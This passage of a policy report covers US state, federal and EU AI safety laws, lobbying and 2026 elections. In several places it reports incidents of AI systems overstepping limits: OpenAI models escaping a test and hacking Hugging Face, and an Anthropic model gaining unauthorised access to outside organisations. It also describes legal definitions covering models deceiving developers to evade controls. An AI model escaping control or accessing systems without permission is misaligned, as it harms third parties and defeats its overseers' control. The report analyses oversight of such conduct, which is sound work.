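The campaign's larger losses all concern the state's power to overrule a company. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to block a model's release on the grounds that it was too dangerous. SB 53 instead lets the attorney general seek a fine if a company doesn't publish its documents, lies about them, fails to report an incident or breaks its own rules. The fine is capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that SB 53 can fine.

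*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes late amendments that narrowed who counts as a whistleblower. Suppose an engineer who trains models, and has no safety duties, thinks a project could kill thousands of people, though it breaks no law. SB 1047 would have protected the engineer's report to the attorney general. SB 53's special protection doesn't cover this engineer. California's general whistleblower law might, but it mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

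### SB 53's first year

California's attorney general does not appear to have fined or sued anyone under SB 53 by early December 2026.

This is weak evidence that companies are obeying the law. Incident reports are confidential, and the first anonymised summary of them isn't due until 2027. Only the attorney general can bring a case, so a campaigner who suspects a violation can complain but can't sue.

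The law's main test so far went badly. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the incident, and that Wiener considered this gap a mistake. The gap seems to come from SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident", which includes losing control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is injured, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

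SB 1047 had a wider definition. It covered a model doing something no user had requested, and the critical failure of a developer's controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The hack fits this definition much better, though OpenAI might have disputed that it increased that risk. If the hack qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to the attorney general within 72 hours.

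The gap undermines the best argument for SB 53. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of the law's first year, describes a dilemma in which governments that regulate AI too early may lock in bad rules, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this by producing evidence on which to base later rules. That is a sensible aim, but evidence about models escaping their developers' control is what such a law most needs to collect, and the definition leaves out escapes that happen not to injure anyone. (One of the study's authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led Newsom's expert group, so it is not a detached assessment.)

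In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Campaigners can take some credit for the law's existence, but an embarrassing accident seems to have done more to change OpenAI's position than two years of lobbying.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill than SB 53 three months before California acted. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers had 72 hours to report incidents. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that, and the attorney general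 could also ask a court to order a company to comply.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after she and the legislature agreed to replace most of it. In her signing memorandum, she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed changes on 27 March 2026. This arrangement, which New York governors often use, means the strong version became law but will never take effect. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reported that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

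The replacement, the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, copies much of SB 53 almost word for word. It drops the ban on risky releases and the attorney general's power to seek a court order under the act. It also cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of the original, or $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York kept the 72-hour deadline but adopted California's narrow definition of an incident, so its law probably would not require a developer to report an escape like the one at OpenAI either.

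Parts of the final act go beyond SB 53. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements. That office could probably close the gap in the definition without another bill. From 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, before large developers develop or operate a frontier model in New York, they must also file a statement saying who owns them and whom to contact, and renew it every two years.

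### Audits in Illinois

Illinois moved much faster. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill that became its AI law had been idle for about a year when senators revived it in May 2026, with the first new amendment on 11 May. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it six days later by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

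The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same thresholds as the other two laws and adopts New York's 72-hour deadline and fines. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, a duty that California lost with the veto. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of getting it.

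These audits cover less than SB 1047's would have. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has published what the law requires and followed its own framework. SB 1047's auditors would also have checked whether the company had taken reasonable care to prevent critical harm and obeyed the ban on risky releases. A company with a lax framework could easily pass an Illinois audit by following that framework and publishing the required information.

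| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Illinois SB 315, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main company threshold | $100 million spent on training computation | $500 million annual revenue | $500 million annual revenue |
| Ban on risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, narrower definition | 72 hours, narrower definition |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
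| Maximum fine, first and later | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million, $3 million |
| Start | Would have been 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

### Was it a recovery or a dilution?

Supporters of lawful campaigning can call the sequence a defeat followed by a recovery, while sceptics can call it steady dilution. We can check both against the individual duties.

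State AI safety bills got weaker up to September 2025, but the laws that took effect, or soon will, have been getting stronger. The August amendments weakened SB 1047, and SB 53 was weaker still. New York's final act is somewhat stronger than SB 53, with a shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat offenders and an office that can add rules. Illinois then added audits to nearly the same package.

The 72-hour deadline and the independent audit, which help outsiders see what a company is doing, have both come back in narrower forms. No state has restored the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the claim for damages or the attorney general's power to seek a court order. These provisions would have let outsiders stop a company or make it pay for the harm it did. New York's legislators tried to restore two of them in 2025, but Hochul's agreement removed them again.

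Political opposition has also shrunk. Nine California senators voted against SB 1047 and eight against SB 53, but in Illinois only five members of the whole legislature voted no. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", as a basis for a national standard. This could be a sign that persuasion works, or that the laws have become cheap enough to comply with that the companies have stopped fighting them. A standard that the largest company likes may also make it harder for a fourth state to go further, because the company can complain about having to follow different rules in different states.

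Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because the big developers operate everywhere. If so, campaigners have won something close to national disclosure rules without Congress, as long as the federal government doesn't override the state laws.

The campaign won an audit requirement, but slowly. SB 1047 would have required the first audits in 2026, and Illinois will require them in 2028, so the veto delayed required audits by at least two years. That delay is tolerable to someone who thinks the danger is decades away. Kaufmyn spoke in 2026 of a risk of extinction within one to three years, and on her timetable the first Illinois audits could come too late.

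The campaign's worst defeats also depended on very few people. Legislators in California and New York voted for a ban on risky releases, and a governor removed it each time. This supports a protester who says majorities don't get what they vote for, but it also suggests a lawful remedy, waiting for a different governor or helping to elect one. Newsom's last term ends in January 2027. His successor might be no keener on SB 1047, but nobody can know until the legislature sends the new governor a similar bill.

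### What no state law does

No state law pauses the training of a frontier model, requires a licence for it or forbids it.

New York and Illinois come closest to licensing, because a large developer may not develop a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement. But neither law lets officials reject a company because its models are dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any fees the company owes. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

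A company would break California law if it promised in its framework to pause training when a model reached some dangerous level of ability, and then kept training. The fine would be at most $1 million per violation, and the company could avoid it by changing the framework before it continued.

Even SB 1047 would not have stopped anyone from training a model. Its ban applied to using and releasing finished models, and a developer with a good enough safety plan could have trained any model. So the votes and vetoes on these bills are good evidence of how state politicians respond to demands for safety plans, audits and liability, but much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a pause or a ban on recursive self-improvement, because none of the bills proposed either.

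## What have lobbying and elections changed in Washington?

Congress could override all three state laws by passing a law of its own, which is called preemption. A federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. AI safety campaigners have helped keep Congress from preempting state AI laws. They have had less success getting Congress to act itself, and by early December 2026 it had not passed a general safety law for frontier AI developers.

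### Attempts to override the states

In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to include a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort. After Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise with him, the moratorium looked likely to survive. On Monday 30 June, Transformer's writer complained that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight", according to the newsletter's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. Blackburn pulled out of the deal within a day. On Tuesday 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

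A campaigner who gave up on Congress on Monday would have been wrong, because the Senate rejected the moratorium on Tuesday. The margin overstates the campaign's influence, though. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium was probably going to lose, and its remaining supporters had little reason to go on record for it. People also opposed it for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as child safety and states' rights. Still, the vote protected substantial state legislation, since the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed their laws only afterwards.

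*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass preemption. Congress didn't pass that either, and President Donald Trump then acted alone. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

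An executive order directs federal officials and can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, director of the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this point within days of the order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists two later moves, neither of which is a statute. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC says the commission lacks that power, and no court had settled the question by late November.

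The threats did some damage without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it before any judge had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". (Colorado's law is mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so this was only an indirect loss for people worried about catastrophe.)

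Advocates lost more directly in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a frontier AI bill that would have required companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The bill died in the state Senate after the Trump administration called it unfixable in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator and plans to reintroduce the bill next session.

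Other states still enacted AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the executive order, and Illinois passed its law the following May. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

The industry has reasons for wanting a single national rule beyond avoiding regulation. At a panel on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers also thinks inconsistent rules would hurt small firms most. These worries are reasonable for AI law in general, since states enacted 131 AI bills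 in 2025, but they are weaker for frontier safety, where three states have largely copied one another and most duties apply only to very large companies. The association's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is weaker still, because nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed speed-up in AI adoption.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious federal bill would both impose safety duties and override state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It would have overridden state laws for three years, a provision that had already caused Trahan trouble, according to Roll Call (2026). On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors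 from each party.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published in July, the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the state laws. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimums and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they follow it. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored one duty for a year could owe $365 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

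Each of the biggest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a federal licence, to judge whether its precautions are good enough. The benchmark is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This goes well beyond the Illinois audit, which a company can pass by following its own framework, even if that framework is lax. However, nobody knows how to compare those benefits and risks precisely.

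The bill would also close the gap in the state laws' definition of a reportable incident. The bill's summary lists "loss of control" without mentioning injury, so an escape like the one from OpenAI's test in 2026 would probably count.

The emergency clause is the most interesting one for anyone who wants a pause. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend a company's development or use of a frontier model after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, while a final order would last up to 90 and could be renewed on a new finding. No state law includes a similar power, and SB 1047 didn't either.

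The bill is still far from what the people outside Anthropic want. The secretary could stop only one developer's model at a time, and only in an emergency. The threat would have to be "imminent", a requirement that has also defeated protesters who plead necessity in court, and a company working steadily on recursive self-improvement might never meet it. The secretary, a member of Trump's cabinet, would be allowed but not required to issue an order. The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on such grounds.

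In exchange, the July version would preempt state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Despite the word "new," the summary lists the existing California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets. States would keep their powers over other matters, including the protection of minors.

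Trahan has since changed position. On 19 November, after the midterms, she published an outline that replaces the clause with "floor preemption", which would let states keep rules that protect people more than the federal law does. That change would remove most of the danger to the state laws, but she has not released the full text, and someone would have to decide which rules count as more protective.

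By then, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 expires, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

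Two other proposals come closer to licensing or a pause. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. Neither proposal has become law. No bill to ban superintelligence or stop frontier training altogether appears to have reached a vote in either chamber, so campaigners have to infer that Congress rejects the protesters' main demands.

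### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies must report their federal lobbying spending each quarter. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Nvidia had spent $80,000 in the same quarter of 2024. These totals cover everything a company lobbied about, so readers can't tell from them how much was spent fighting safety laws. Nvidia also cares a great deal about export rules for its chips, and Anthropic has supported some of the rules that its competitors opposed.

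Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The best known, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the group was disclosing no new donations for the previous quarter, and that committees favouring safety rules had become a major source of money.

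By 6 November, the industry's committees had spent $27.9 million and committees that wanted more regulation had spent $44.4 million, according to an analysis of campaign finance filings in *The AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of AI (Gage, 2026). The $44.4 million combines spending by two networks with different aims.

| Network | Main donors | Aim | Result in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
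| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Light regulation, with one federal law for all states | Lost three competitive races, won safe seats and a Florida district |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its non-profit arm), Anthropic's chief executive and researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
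| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Making AI industry money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they targeted lost |

The industry's main committee lost most of the contests it cared about in this election, and it still had more than $20 million unspent at the end. That makes the election a poor example of Big Tech buying elections, which the student who occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in August complained keeps happening.

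But the student could reply that a different AI company paid for much of the other side. Anthropic, whose doors protesters block, gave $40 million, and a company that sells frontier AI has an obvious reason to prefer audits to a ban. Advocates of mandatory testing now have rich allies in electoral politics, but people who want Anthropic to stop its research on self-improving AI can't expect the company to fund their campaign.

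The AI industry's spending failed most clearly in the South Carolina Senate race. Leading the Future's network spent $3.2 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, according to federal filings, or $4.8 million according to press reports. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won in a state long considered out of reach for Democrats. The nickname suggests that Andrews's campaign saw a link to the AI industry as a weakness. Its effect on the vote can't be determined, because Democrats were winning almost everywhere that night.

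The result was different in Florida's 25th congressional district. Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat supported by the industry's Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican supported by the safety movement's Public First.

Party explains these results better than AI money does. All four of the Public First Democrats whom Gage names won, while four of the group's five Republicans lost. Gage also credits the two populist committees with a perfect record of 11 successes, but both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they defeated ten people. Nine were Republicans, in a terrible year for their party. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles, whose defeat owes less to the national mood.

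Scott Wiener, one of the Public First winners, wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will represent San Francisco in the House from January.

### Competing readings of the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they were on course for as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed guardrails on AI and that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

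Hashim disagrees about why people voted as they did, but not about what may follow. He thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the winners will now decide what happens to AI. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85* that more people said the same about government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war, even though their newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, which would have reason to claim a victory.

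Hashim's reading fits the race results better. But for lawful campaigning, it may not matter much whether AI won the election. Members of Congress respond to what they think voters and donors will punish, so they have less reason to fear an industry committee that has lost the races it spent heavily on than one that hasn't yet spent its money.

Voters did decide one AI question directly. By Gage's count, they voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, with almost 20 of the measures in Ohio. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data centre capacity. If anything like that happened, lawful local votes would slow AI development far more than blocking an office door has. But the slowdown would be a side effect, since many of these voters were worried about electricity bills and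 water. Companies can also build elsewhere.

### The White House Accord

While Congress was stuck, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Despite its name, the accord is not specifically about superintelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that an executive order issued the same day as the accord directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

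The administration set deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had already met in October. It commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked the Pentagon official Emil Michael to set up ways of reporting incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin.

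On paper, the accord brings change quickly. The companies are supposed to have auditors a year before the Illinois audit requirement begins, and Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" only two weeks before signing. But a company that hires a weak auditor, or fires a good one, would break a promise but no law. Wiener criticized voluntary commitments for the same reason when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The accord also includes no commitment to stop building anything.

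Trump's views on binding rules are unclear. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. He was more definite on 19 November, when, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

### What the new Congress can do without the president

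From January 2027, Democrats can do several things that Trump can't veto. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to put AI at the top of its agenda and to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. A committee could order an AI company's executives to testify under oath about extinction risk, which Kaufmyn's lawyers failed to arrange with Sam Altman. A Senate majority can also block the president's nominees. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, adds spending negotiations. Democrats could try to put safety rules into a budget or defence bill that Trump wants to sign, as Republicans tried to do with the moratorium.

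The easiest thing for Democrats to do is block any statute preempting the state laws, since it would have to pass both houses. To stop the Justice Department from suing states, they would have to pass a law or restrict the department's budget, and either would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

New duties for AI companies are harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. If Democrats hold 56 seats, they need four Republicans, which Hashim thinks they can get. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even with the highest seat totals Hashim gave, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to vote against their own president. Republicans have broken with Trump's allies before to remove the AI moratorium from a bill, but overriding a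 veto is much harder.

Hashim nevertheless predicts that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass in the first months of 2027. It would require testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Requiring approval would be a form of licensing, which no state has enacted. He thinks Trump might sign the bill, partly because AI companies are becoming less hostile to regulation. But he made that prediction the morning after the election, two weeks before Trump spoke against robust regulation, and he says nothing is certain with Trump.

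The schedule would be tight even if he is right. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its main rules. If a similar bill became law in March 2027, those rules would be due that September. That is soon enough to be useful on most views of the danger, and perhaps even on Kaufmyn's timetable.

An international ban on superintelligence depends on the president even more than a domestic law does. The president negotiates treaties, and the Senate can only approve or reject the ones it receives. Congress could pass a resolution asking for talks, but Trump would be free to ignore it until his term ends in January 2029.

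## What have the EU AI Act and the international summits secured?

American AI companies must obey European law to sell in Europe, and Donald Trump cannot veto it as he can an act of Congress. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act put legal duties on the developers of the most capable models in August 2025, five months before California's SB 53 took effect, and its fines are far larger than SB 53's. By contrast, four international summits between 2023 and 2026 produced declarations and company pledges that are not legally binding.

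### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and places extra duties on developers of those with "systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission, the EU's executive, lists loss of control, cyberattacks and nuclear or biological incidents as examples in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

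The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws and the same as the limit Stop AI would first set on training. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. The Commission has been reviewing the number, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

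The extra duties are in Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces. Developers must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that come from developing the model
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
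- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty, to reduce the risk, makes the Act stronger than the American state laws, which mainly hold a company to its own framework, however lax. Under the Act, the AI Office can object that a framework isn't good enough. But the Act doesn't define how much risk is too much, so any objection would probably lead to a long argument between experts.

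*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer that breaks the rules, intentionally or through negligence, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million. The same company would risk $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing to answer a formal question or giving a misleading answer. The developer gets a hearing first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise the fine.

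These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and ignoring such a request can lead to a fine. American campaigners wanted a similar power in California, where the legislature voted in 2024 to let the attorney general seek such measures in court, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

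The AI Act applies only to the European market. If the EU recalled a model, its developer could comply by switching it off for European customers and keep training its successor in San Francisco. Losing those customers would hurt the company, perhaps enough to make it fix a specific problem, but the recall would not pause development.

### How frontier models got into the Act

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI by how people used it and barely addressed general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of what it called foundation models.

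In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, opposed this. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no fines at first. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. That December, negotiators reached a compromise that would place light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on only the most capable.

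That was a substantial win for ordinary lobbying. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that had pressed for including general-purpose models, and the three governments failed to keep binding rules out. This all happened before Reichstadter and Kirchner launched Stop AI. Campaigners don't deserve most of the credit, because ChatGPT had suddenly made the subject impossible for the Parliament to ignore. But the episode is evidence against the claim that the industry always gets its way once powerful governments take its side.

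### The Code of Practice

The three governments got part of what they wanted, because a voluntary code fills in most of the detail. Independent experts drafted it with companies and campaigners taking part, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter is relevant only to developers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code can show they obey the Act by following it.

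Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. The Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the other chapters as "overreach", and that the first list had no Chinese companies.

Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

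Meta's refusal matters less than it may seem, because a company that stays out of the Code still has every duty in Article 55 and must persuade the Commission that it has met them by other adequate means. It also gives up some leniency, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Refusing to sign a White House pledge has no such consequences, because no law backs the pledge.

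The Code also covers incidents like the Hugging Face hack, which SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report. Under the Code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone is injured. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act.

### What the Omnibus delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the Act. The resulting law, usually called the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed a large part of the Act, and people who think lawful victories never last sometimes cite it as evidence.

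The delayed rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, are delayed until August 2028. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready. The Omnibus also softened a duty to train staff about AI, but it strengthened the Act with a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

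The Omnibus left the duties on frontier models in place. The amended timetable, given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, keeps the start dates of August 2025 for the duties and August 2026 for the fines. Mondaq warned businesses not to mistake the Omnibus for "a broad pause" on regulation. Campaigners against biased hiring software have good reason to be angry about the Omnibus, but people worried about humans losing control of AI lost very little by it.

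### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls the AI Office's technical discussions with companies the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases in which those discussions aren't enough.

The AI Office used its formal powers within a month anyway, sending its first written requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how much access they give outside testers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies got questions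 about copyright. A company can be fined for ignoring the follow-up request, but not for ignoring the first one.

The Hugging Face hack and a second set of incidents, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, then gave the AI Office specific events to ask about. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

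On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the answers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, wrote that formal investigations could open before the end of the month. The AI Office does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model. We can infer little from the lack of fines, because four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers and much of what a good regulator achieves at this stage happens in private.

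The AI Office's size is more worrying. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that a similar number worked on safety across the whole office. They supervise companies that spend more on a single training run than the office could spend in years. The Commission can appoint independent experts to help with evaluations, and a panel of 60 scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, advises it.

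It is also legally unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Lawyers told reporters that this puts testing outside the AI Office's authority.

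The Commission has at least two replies. Article 55 requires developers to address risks that come from a model's development, which would mean little if the Act did not cover anything before release. The research exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", and a model that breaks into another company's servers is arguably operating in those conditions. But neither company meant to run a real-world test, and Article 55 applies only to models that meet the definition. The Commission's position is probably stronger if the escaped model was already on sale, or was a version of one that was. If nobody outside the company had ever used it, the lawyers may well be right.

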